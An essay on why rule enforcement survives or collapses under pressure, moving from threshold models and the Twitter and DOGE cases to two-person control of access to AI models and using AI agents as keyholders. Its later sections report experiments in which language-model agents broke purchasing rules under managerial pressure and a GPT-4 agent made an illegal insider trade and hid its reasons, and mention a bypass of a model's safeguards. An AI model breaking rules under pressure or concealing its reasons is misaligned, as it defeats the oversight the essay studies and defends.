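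The economist Kaushik Basu argues in *The republic of beliefs* (2018) that a law is only words on paper, and that it works by leading people to expect the same behaviour from each other. These people include police officers, their superiors and judges, who also choose how to act. A speeding fine, for example, costs a driver nothing unless an officer writes the ticket. Economists often treat a new law as a change in penalties, whereas Basu calls his account the focal point approach. A focal point is an obvious choice that lets people coordinate, such as the station clock where two friends who have lost each other will both think to wait.

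Basu set out the idea in a 2015 World Bank working paper, which starts from a common complaint in developing countries that laws look good on paper but nobody implements them. His approach also explains how a law that once worked can stop working without anyone amending it. The rules against diverting chips to China stayed the same throughout the Megaspeed affair, but officers who heard that colleagues' cases had stalled had less reason to expect anyone to follow up their own.

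One objection to Basu's theory is that some people comply from conviction, whatever others do. Hurwicz's intervenors do, and Brazilian officials with a strong commitment to public service were more willing to object to a harmful policy. Basu could reply that people also want a clear conscience, so an officer with strong convictions is responding to different rewards. That is a fair answer, but it means his theory can't predict what an office will do unless we know how many such people work there.

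### Ten officers and their thresholds

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model that allows for both conviction and expectation. He supposed that each person in a crowd will join a riot once a certain number of others have, and called this number the person's threshold. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, they all riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only the person with a threshold of 0 riots.

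The same reasoning applies to keeping a rule. Suppose each of ten export officers will keep enforcing a rule only while enough of the other nine do. The boldest will enforce it alone, the next needs one colleague to enforce it too, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs all nine. While all ten enforce the rule, each has nine colleagues doing the same, so nobody has a reason to stop.

Suppose the office loses some of its outside backing, and each officer now needs one more enforcing colleague than before. The most cautious officer needs ten but has only nine, and stops enforcing. The other nine officers now have eight enforcing colleagues each, so the one who needs nine stops as well. The officer who needs eight stops next, and this continues until only the boldest is left. That officer used to act alone but now needs one colleague, and so stops too. Enforcement has fallen from ten officers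 to zero, although each became only slightly more cautious.

A different team could survive the same loss of support. Suppose that afterwards five officers are still secure enough to act alone, and the other five will act only if at least one, two, three, four and five colleagues do, respectively. All ten would then continue. Even if the five cautious officers stopped for a month, they would start again, because each would see five colleagues still acting and none needs more than five.

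Under the model, a superior could also stop enforcement without reducing the team's backing. In the first team, the superior would only have to reassign the one officer who acts alone. The most cautious of the remaining nine would then have only eight colleagues and would stop, and the others would follow. In the team with five secure officers, the superior would have to reassign all five.

| Team | Colleagues each officer needs | Still enforcing |
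|---|---|---|
| Ten officers with full backing | 0 to 9 | 10 of 10 |
| The same team after losing some backing | 1 to 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Full backing, but the officer who needs nobody is moved | 1 to 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Full backing, but the officer who needs five is moved | 0 to 4 and 6 to 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Five secure officers and five cautious ones | 0 for five officers, 1 to 5 for the rest | 10 of 10 |
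| The same team with four secure officers moved | 0 to 5 | 6 of 6 |
| The same team with all five secure officers moved | 1 to 5 | 0 of 5 |

These examples exaggerate how fragile an office is. The first team collapses because its thresholds are evenly spaced and the most cautious officer has only the minimum number of colleagues they need. A real team would usually have some slack, and nobody has measured the thresholds of export officers.

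Officers also have to guess what their colleagues are doing. Someone who is stalling a case looks much like someone who is working on it, so a team may keep going for a while after several members have given up. A false rumour that others have given up could also make people stop. A manager who wants enforcement to last can show the whole team a list of open cases with the latest step taken on each. The manager should worry most about losing the people who would carry on alone.

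### Twitter's staff limit what outsiders can see

Twitter's security staff did work much like that of access employees at an AI company. In late 2022 they lost most of their internal support within weeks and were left with an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

In 2011 and again in 2022, Twitter had settled FTC charges that it misled users about their data. In the second case, the government alleged that the company had targeted advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses it had collected for account security. Twitter paid $150 million and accepted an order that, among other things, required it to control who could access systems holding users' information.

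Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, and the company laid off about half its workforce on 4 November. Within days the heads of privacy, information security and compliance had all resigned, leaving no one on the committee that worked out how to comply with the Federal Trade Commission's order. The former security chief later testified that about half of the company's security controls no longer had anyone in charge of them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023). When another manager asked where to report security incidents, Musk told him, "just go straight to me".

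In early December Musk reportedly told staff to give an outside journalist "full access to everything at Twitter. . . . No limits at all." According to a letter from the FTC to Congress (2024), staff first assigned the journalist a company laptop and an internal account intended to have more privileges than an ordinary employee's. Longtime security employees then intervened because they feared this would expose users' private information and breach the order. In the end, employees looked things up for the outsiders, who had no direct access to the systems.

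The FTC had an interest in telling the story this way. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused its chair, Lina Khan, of using the order as a weapon against Musk, according to the Daily Caller's *Biden-Harris FTC Chair Lina Khan ‘Weaponized’ Agency Against Elon Musk* (2024). But the account rests on sworn testimony from two former security managers, and any bias at the FTC wouldn't change the facts about access. The order's effect is harder to judge, because experienced security staff might have objected to an outsider with unlimited access even without it.

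The order did not preserve every safeguard. Musk wanted servers moved to another data centre within days or weeks, and staff moved them without first wiping the data, although company policy required it. The company also launched its paid verification service, Twitter Blue, without the usual privacy and security review, and suspended it a day later after people used it to impersonate others. One manager saw a text message, apparently from Musk, with orders to give an assistant immediate access to certain systems and to fire anyone in the way.

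The most likely explanation for the difference is delay. Letting the journalists access the data only through an employee took little time and still gave Musk most of what he wanted, whereas wiping the servers or reviewing Twitter Blue properly would have delayed his plans. Staff who can offer a quick alternative that satisfies the rule will probably have more success than staff who can only ask for more time.

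Musk could dismiss the security staff, but he could not cancel the order. In 2023 the company, by then called X Corp., asked a court to end it and failed. The U.S. Department of Justice had responded that X had to ask the FTC first, because the duties came from the FTC's own administrative order.

X has since asked the FTC to set the order aside or end it this year, and the FTC (2026) invited public comment on the request in June. X argues that Twitter no longer exists, that the people responsible have left and that the order costs it millions of dollars for no purpose. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), senators object that granting the request would let any offender escape the FTC by changing its name.

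The FTC apparently had not decided by early December 2026, but the Trump administration had told the agency in its AI Action Plan to seek to change or set aside orders that unduly burden AI innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. The agency was also down to two commissioners in September, and it cannot act on a tied vote, as Mondaq's *The FTC’s Two-Commissioner Deadlock’s Impact On Antitrust Policy* explains. One commissioner could therefore keep the order in force by voting against X, but could also block a case against X for breaking it. A security employee at X can cite the same text today as in 2022, but has much less reason to expect the FTC to act on it.

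### Treasury and USAID officials face demands from DOGE

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes about 90 percent of federal payments, according to Fortune (2025). After another agency certifies that a payment is due, the bureau sends the money. On 20 January 2025 President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and ordered agency heads to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified computer systems.

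Treasury staff therefore had a written instruction from someone entitled to give it, and could not properly refuse all access. But the president's order left the privacy and security laws in place, and access to a payment system does not include authority to stop payments.

David Lebryk, a career official of more than 30 years, was acting Treasury secretary when DOGE's representatives asked the department to stop payments by USAID, the foreign aid agency. According to CNN, he replied by email that he doubted the Treasury could legally stop a payment once another agency had certified it. He suggested that the State Department, which oversaw USAID, could rescind the payments instead. Tom Krause, the leading DOGE official at the Treasury, answered that Lebryk himself might face legal risk if he did not comply.

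Lebryk left before the end of January, after also resisting DOGE's attempts to get into the payment system. In June the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan group, named him federal employee of the year, according to Michigan Public (2025). By then Krause, who had demanded access to the system, had taken on the delegated duties of fiscal assistant secretary, Lebryk's permanent post.

The career staff who stayed still tried to limit the access. Joseph Gioeli (2025), the bureau's deputy commissioner, told a court in *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* that they saw risks to payments and sensitive data. They required Marko Elez, DOGE's technical specialist, to connect only through a bureau laptop, and they intended to let him read data but not change it. Krause got no account of his own and watched over bureau staff's shoulders as they opened the systems for him.

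GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) shows that these limits only partly worked. Between 31 January and 1 February, after several amendments to Elez's access request, the bureau mistakenly gave him the power to change data in one payment system. He apparently didn't know he had this power and changed nothing. He never signed the bureau's security rules or completed its security training, and he sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval. The bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 safeguards GAO examined.

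GAO also found that because Krause had no account, the logs did not link any viewing to him, and the bureau could not give a full list of the systems he had seen. Twitter's arrangement for journalists could have the same problem. An employee who looks things up for an outsider should record who asked, what they saw and why.

DOGE did get help with foreign aid. Treasury's leaders approved a process to help agencies pause foreign aid payments, according to *Affidavit of Vona Robinson* (2025), a sworn statement by an official at the bureau. The DOGE team was to flag payments for the State Department to review, which left the decision closer to where Lebryk had said it belonged. His objection may have influenced this, or the department's lawyers may have reached the same view without him.

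Courts intervened only after DOGE had access. Within about a week, one judge allowed read-only access for Krause and Elez alone. On 21 February another judge barred the Treasury from giving access to people without proper vetting and security clearances, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOGE Access to Treasury Payment Systems*. That court later allowed access for another DOGE team member once he had completed training and filed a financial disclosure, according to the government's *Memorandum of law in support of motion to dissolve the preliminary injunction* (2025). So the lawsuit made the Treasury apply requirements that it had neglected with Elez, though it did not keep DOGE out.

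According to press reports in early February 2025, USAID's director of security, John Voorhees, and his deputy, Brian McGill, refused to let DOGE staff into restricted areas with classified material because some of them lacked sufficient security clearance. The agency put both men on leave, and DOGE staff got in that weekend. A DOGE official denied that anyone had seen classified material without proper clearance.

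### What backing was left in each case

| Case | Backing that remained | What staff did | Did outsiders get access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, December 2022 | An FTC order that Musk could not cancel | Put employees between the outsiders and the data | Only through employees |
| Treasury, January to February 2025 | Lebryk's support until he left, and later the courts | Lebryk objected and left, while others set limits | Yes, with limits that partly failed |
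| USAID, February 2025 | No effective support inside the agency | Two security officials refused | Yes, within days |

These cases fit the idea that support lasts longer when the person applying the pressure can't remove it. The FTC order remained in place after every senior official responsible for it had left. Lebryk's support ended when he left. Voorhees and McGill had security rules on their side, but nobody in charge of the agency would uphold those rules, and no court acted in time.

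Three cases are too few to establish this, and they differ in other ways. Musk reportedly gave his orders at Twitter through other people, and Milgram's volunteers obeyed less when the experimenter was out of the room. DOGE's staff were at the Treasury and USAID in person, with the president's support. The journalists could do their work without direct access, whereas DOGE wanted to study the systems themselves.

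The Treasury case also counts against the simplest version of the threshold example. Lebryk was the official most clearly willing to act alone, but his colleagues did not all give up when he left. They did not refuse, but they kept as many restrictions as they could. Staff can often partly enforce a rule, so a loss of backing may weaken enforcement well before ending it.

### Losing law, money, political protection or foreign help

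Hurwicz said that carrying out a law takes legislation, money and information. Staff who run AI controls also need political protection, and export officers need foreign governments' permission to gather information abroad. The effect of losing support depends on which of these is lost.

If Congress repeals an export control, or BIS properly withdraws it, officers should stop enforcing it. The control's protection is then lost entirely, but anyone can see that it is gone. X's employees are in a more awkward position because their order remains in force while its enforcer may be losing interest.

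An agency that loses funding usually enforces less, but its remaining staff can still be honest. If BIS lost three of its 12 officers abroad, it would complete about 400 fewer end-use checks a year, a drop of more than a fifth. The other nine could still report truthfully on every site they visited. Congress usually sets agency budgets a year at a time, which gives an office some warning. A company can make cuts much faster, as Twitter did when it left half its security controls with no one responsible for them within weeks.

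Officers can lose political protection after one phone call, even if the law and the budget stay the same. Of the kinds of support they can lose, this one carries the greatest risk that rules will quietly go unenforced, because its loss can make every officer more cautious at once while outsiders see the same rules and the same number of staff. Officers then need support from someone their superior does not control, such as a court or a congressional committee.

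Foreign cooperation matters most for checks on chips that have already left the United States. BIS agents worked with Singaporean officers when they visited Megaspeed in June 2025, and in China they cannot visit a company without the government's agreement. If a foreign government stops helping, officers can still propose an unverified rating and put the company on the watch list. BIS announced in October 2022 that it would start restricting companies if their government blocked a check for 60 days, and could move them to the Entity List after another 60 days. An office can therefore withstand the loss of foreign help if its leaders are willing to restrict companies whose governments refuse checks, but otherwise a foreign government can end the checks by not answering requests.

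BIS's criminal investigators can probably resist pressure longest. Their powers come from statute, they have some protection from dismissal, and they can take evidence to federal prosecutors. Export control officers abroad have similar job protection but can lose access to the sites they are supposed to check.

Employees who control model access at an AI company are easier to remove, but they may keep to their rules for some time if an outside order binds their employer, as one bound Twitter. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was such an order, although the department that issued it could relax it within weeks. Employees who rely only on company policy will probably follow it until an executive with authority over the policy loses patience.

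CAISI's evaluators may be the government staff most exposed to a loss of outside support, because they depend on developers' willingness to send them models. If developers stopped, the evaluators could keep their civil service jobs but have nothing to test.

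## Dividing and automating control over access to AI models

If one employee can grant access to a model alone, an executive who wants it granted only needs to find one who will comply. A company can make this harder by requiring a second person's approval, so that someone can still refuse after the first person gives in. The requirement has to cover everyone who can change access, usually a larger group than the people who review applications.

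### Who can open, widen or cut access

When a hospital's security team wants to use a restricted model, at least five groups can affect what it gets. Job titles differ between companies, but the powers are roughly these:

| Group | Can open or widen access by | Can cut access by |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineers | Letting people or systems reach the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Revoking that permission |
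| Safeguards teams | Approving vetted users and loosening filters | Blocking accounts and tightening filters |
| Account staff | Agreeing looser terms in a customer's contract | Suspending the customer |
| Executives | Releasing a model or amending the policy | Withdrawing the model |
| Cloud partners | Offering the model on their own platforms | Ceasing to serve it |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look harmful. Safeguards teams decide how harmful a request must look before a classifier blocks it. An employee who can change that setting can widen or narrow access for every customer at once, without reviewing individual applications.

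Sometimes a developer has no technical control over how its model is used. The Pentagon used a version of Anthropic's model called Claude Gov through partners' platforms, under limits that existed only in the contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

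Widening access is often the right decision. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. Staff who treated every request for looser filters as improper pressure would be doing their jobs badly, and requiring a second approval also delays honest requests.

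### What developers have promised about insiders

Developers' public commitments on insiders are mostly about theft. In 2024 the research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop. Level 1 was meant to stop amateurs and level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 added criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. The levels gave companies a common vocabulary, but they measure how hard it is to steal a model, so a company could reach level 5 and still let its chief executive give anyone access without a second person's approval.

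OpenAI said in 2024 that staff needed approval from more than one person to access the storage holding its model weights, and that this access was temporary. Anthropic announced two-party authorization for access to its weights in May 2025. Neither statement applied the rule to loosening a safeguard for a customer, which an impatient executive is more likely to want than access to the weights. Both companies may have changed their arrangements since.

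California and New York require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but set no minimum standard for the plan, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by committing its signatories to protect against insider threats.

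Delaney and colleagues suggest that a developer give regulators information about insiders, including how many people hold each level of access, how it vets them, what security violations it has recorded and how it logs their activity. They suggest keeping these details confidential because a malicious insider could use them as a guide.

The number of people at each level would also help in judging resistance to pressure. If 40 employees can each loosen a filter alone, an executive who wants it loosened has to persuade only the most compliant one. But the guide treats an insider as someone working against the company, so a regulator worried about pressure should add its own questions. The most important is probably whether the chief executive can appoint a new keyholder overnight.

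### The arithmetic of two keyholders

A simple calculation shows how much a second keyholder might help. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose a keyholder approves an improper request with probability 0.05 when nobody is pressuring them, perhaps because the request looks genuine, and with probability 0.6 under pressure. Suppose also that one improper request in ten comes with pressure.

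| Who must approve | Calculation | Improper requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 | 10.5% |
| Two under the same boss | 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.6² | 3.8% |
| Three under the same boss | 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.6³ | 2.2% |
| Two under separately pressured bosses | 0.105 × 0.105 | 1.1% |

Two keyholders who share a boss let through many more improper requests than two with separate bosses, because pressure reaches both at once. With a shared boss, about 38 of 1,000 improper requests succeed, and 36 of those are among the 100 that come with pressure. Moving one keyholder under a separate boss helps more than adding a third to the same team.

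The calculation optimistically assumes that two people under the same pressure still decide independently. If the second keyholder gives in 90 percent of the time after seeing the first do so, the figure for two keyholders under the same boss rises from 3.8 to 5.6 percent. If the second signs whatever the first has signed, it returns to 10.5 percent, and the second keyholder adds no protection. Each keyholder should therefore decide before learning what the other decided.

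A boss can also repeat a request that has been refused. Two keyholders under the same pressure approve a request 36 percent of the time, so a boss who could make three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 74 percent of the time. People who have refused once may refuse again, but the boss might go to different people. A company with ten keyholders should assign requests by rota and send any repeated request to whoever refused it, with the refusal attached.

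The 1.1 percent in the last row is the hardest figure to achieve. Separate managers are not enough if both answer to the same chief executive, who can pressure both to remove a filter. A keyholder in the security department may be independent enough to resist a sales director, but to resist the chief executive, the second keyholder would have to answer to someone else, such as a board committee or a cloud partner with its own reasons for caution.

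### Two people to open, one to close

Requiring two approvals makes sense for opening access, but the same rule would be dangerous for closing it. Suppose a customer turns out to be a front for criminals, and each of the two keyholders fails to act 10.5 percent of the time. If either can cut the customer off alone, and pressure reaches them separately, access wrongly stays open 1.1 percent of the time. If both must agree, it stays open 19.9 percent of the time, because access continues if either fails to act.

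Wrongly granting access is also harder to reverse than wrongly cutting it off. A customer cut off by mistake can usually have access back within a few days. In the same time, an attacker given an unfiltered model may find a hospital's security holes, and will still know them after the account is closed.

Letting either of two keyholders cut off a customer alone leads to more wrongful closures than requiring both to agree. Suppose each keyholder would independently cut off 2 percent of legitimate customers in a year by mistake. Out of 1,000 customers, the company would wrongly cut off about 40 if either keyholder could act alone, and fewer than one if both had to agree. Some of the 40 might be defending a network against an attack. The rule also helps anyone who wants a customer cut off for a bad reason, such as an official with a grudge or a competitor with a friend in the company, because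 they only have to persuade one person.

A company can reduce the disruption from closures by requiring two people to review each one within a day and sign a decision either to reopen access or to keep it shut. Closures should not expire automatically, because a boss could then restore access by telling the reviewers to do nothing. The company can also limit what one person may close. For example, an employee acting alone might be allowed to suspend one account, but have to call in an executive within an hour of pausing a model for everyone.

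Partly closing access to a model does less harm than closing it completely, because legitimate users still get some help. For example, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model for general use in mid-2026, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model.

### The Pentagon punishes a refusal

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written with the surveillance AI would make possible in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

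On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

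Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misused the statute. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

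On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other statute in a 2–1 ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while this one covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant.

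Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

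The California injunction also stands, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, but it does not cover the second designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that "the government only had to win once". The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbidding contractors to use it in defence work, though other agencies may still use it. Anthropic says the blacklisting has lost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

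The dispute did not test whether Anthropic's access staff would resist pressure, because the Pentagon made its demand openly, to the people entitled to change the contract. If Amodei had agreed, employees who applied the new terms would have been following the rules. But the dispute showed how much a refusal can hurt a company. The next time a powerful customer wants a restriction lifted, the executives will remember that, and so will a keyholder who owns shares in the company.

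A restriction at one company may also achieve little if other companies drop it. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns.

### A signed order shuts two models down for everyone

Anthropic faced a different kind of demand in June 2026. It had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of cyberdefenders. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and their findings reached the government.

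Anthropic and the government describe 12 June differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. A senior official told Politico that the government had been "begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused.

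Either way, Anthropic took the models down because of a written order, not a phone call. It received the is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company disagreed with the order but was complying with it.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because the Pentagon was a customer asking for different terms. It could also refuse the demand made by phone because the caller had not invoked any legal power. The letter, by contrast, came from an official with apparent authority, cited a statute and threatened penalties. Anthropic was therefore consistent in refusing in February and complying in June. An access employee can apply the same distinction by asking whether the person making the demand is only requesting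 a change or has lawfully imposed one.

However, waiting for a letter can be risky. Nine hours passed between the phone call and the shutdown, a long time if the threat was as serious as officials believed. Under a rule that lets one person close access, a safeguards manager could have paused Fable at 1 p.m. and reviewed the decision that evening. Whether the manager should have done so depends on the evidence, and Anthropic says the caller offered none.

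Later tests by Anthropic suggest that the danger was small. Several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic closed both models to everyone because it could not identify the foreign users in time. The order also covered its own foreign employees, including any engineers who might have helped to repair Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could perhaps have checked Mythos's few users one by one, but Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people. A company that wants to cut off only some users has to build the means beforehand. Here, that would have meant collecting customers' nationalities, which many customers would reasonably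 resent.

Access came back in stages. Lutnick exempted trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

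By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked more coding requests that were harmless, so some of the disruption from the closure continued after it ended. In return for the US lifting controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable new models and set up a 24-hour team to watch for reports of new bypasses.

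OpenAI agreed to limit access to a model without being ordered to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. According to Mayer Brown, an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, said on 26 June that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and called this a "short-term step". Because the company announced the limit as its own policy, its access staff had a clear instruction to follow. But OpenAI's customers had no order to challenge in court, while one of Anthropic's customers sued.

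### Protest and resignation at other developers

There is very little public evidence about how staff who control access to models at OpenAI, Google or xAI respond to pressure from an executive. Most of what is known concerns researchers and managers who protested or left.

Some protested while keeping their jobs. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They publicly backed a competitor against a government that their employers wanted as a customer. This took some courage, but signing a brief is different from refusing a manager's request to change a filter.

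Others resigned, including Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI. He left in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Neither ran customer access. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, was closer to that work. When he resigned in February 2026, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not describe a particular order to weaken a safeguard.

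CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of a small safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left in the previous few weeks. Musk had reportedly complained about restrictions on the company's image generator, which users were using to undress people in photographs. The timing suggests the events may be connected, but the departures alone don't show that anyone ordered the three to remove a safeguard.

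The clearest case of staff changing a company's decision comes from Google. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. The protesting employees were numerous and hard to replace, and the public already knew about the contract. An employee who manages access to an AI model and learns that one customer will get an unfiltered version has none of those advantages.

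Resignations are also a poor measure of resistance because they leave out staff who refused but stayed, and those who complied quietly. For a system with keyholders, it is more useful to know what happens to the post after a keyholder resigns. If the executive who wanted the safeguard removed can choose the successor, the resignation makes the removal easier. Access should stay closed while the post is empty, and someone other than that executive should choose the successor.

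### Whether AI agents would refuse unlawful orders

A company could try to avoid these problems by giving the keyholder's job to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer without constant direction. An agent has no salary to lose and does not get tired of arguing. It can read every application in full and record its reasons for each decision.

*Law-Following AI*, a law article, argues that a government staffed by AI agents built only to be loyal would be much more prone to tyranny. It argues that governments have always depended on people to carry out orders, and some of those people refuse unlawful ones. People obey the law partly because they fear punishment and partly because they respect it. Agents built only to be loyal, which the article calls "AI henchmen", would lack that respect and would break the law whenever this served the person instructing them and the risk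 seemed worth taking.

The article proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws even when instructed to. Anyone who wanted to deploy an agent in government might first have to show that it follows the law. Penalizing violations afterward would be a weak substitute, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state.

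An AI agent would not need to be very reliable to do better than human officials. In the earlier estimate for an imaginary enforcement team, only seven of 20 officials were still applying the rule a month after a superior's phone call. But those seven matter, because the superior can't know in advance who they are. If 20 copies of one agent staffed the office, a wording that persuaded one would probably persuade them all. For the same reason, two copies of one model would make poor joint keyholders. If they always decided alike, they would approve 10.5 percent of improper requests in the earlier example, the same as a single keyholder.

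The proposal also fits access control less well than it fits policing or the army. The article expresses most confidence about central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, and uncertainty about more specialised rules. Export regulations are specialised, and a developer's vetting rules are not law. An agent that followed the law perfectly might still approve an unvetted customer on an executive's word, because doing so would often be legal. To prevent this, the developer would have to design the agent to follow properly adopted company policy as well, and to check whether the person giving the instruction has authority to change that policy.

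If training a model to refuse tasks can count as manipulating it under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that sells the government a law-following agent might worry about being designated too. The government would have a weaker case than it had against Anthropic, because the court stressed tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised by the contract, and no contract can authorise a crime. But officials and developers will not always agree about what is lawful, and the developer now has a financial reason to let officials decide.

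### How agents behave under managerial pressure

Experiments give some idea of how current models behave. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 language models each act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company and recommend a supplier of printer toner. The models' instructions required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered in two.

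When the instructions stated the rule as a firm requirement and mentioned no penalty, 10 of the 12 models followed it every time. Some models complied less often when the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine would be $2,400. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 percent compliance to 34 percent, and seems to have treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. The three models whose developers had emphasised safety in training stayed at 96 percent or higher.

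Agents' compliance fell sharply when managers sent signals such as a general permission to bypass rules, or when the employee making the request pressured them. Stating in the instructions that compliance was mandatory reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. An employee could also sometimes talk a rule-breaking agent back into compliance.

The setting exaggerates the danger somewhat. The researchers told the agent to care about costs, the purchase was trivial, and most of the models were cheap or openly available rather than the strongest on the market. A model may well take more care over access to an unfiltered cyberattack tool than over a toner purchase. But some of the pressure was mild. In one example, a manager with a tight budget simply asked the agent to put savings first.

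For someone designing an office, the most encouraging result is that the agents rarely hid their violations. In 94 percent of more than 6,000 violations, the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasons before breaking it. A reviewer could find most such cases with a text search, which would not work for an officer who lets a file lapse. The remaining 6 percent, or about 360 violations, came disproportionately from a few models, so a company should test for silent violations before choosing a model. The result was worse in an earlier simulation that Okamoto and colleagues describe, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade under pressure from a manager and then hid its reasons from the manager.

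### Giving an agent the power to stop but not to open

These results suggest using agents to close access and check people's work, while two people decide whether to open access. An agent could read every application, compare it with the policy and hold any that did not comply. If a manager talked the agent out of a hold, the two people would still have to approve the application. If the agent held too many applications, customers would be delayed, but the two people could release the held applications.

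The system's code should enforce the requirement for two approvals, so that it does not depend on an agent's judgment. A manager can try to talk an agent out of a rule in its instructions, but this achieves nothing if the software will not unlock the model without two people's credentials. Someone still controls that software, so changing it should also take two people.

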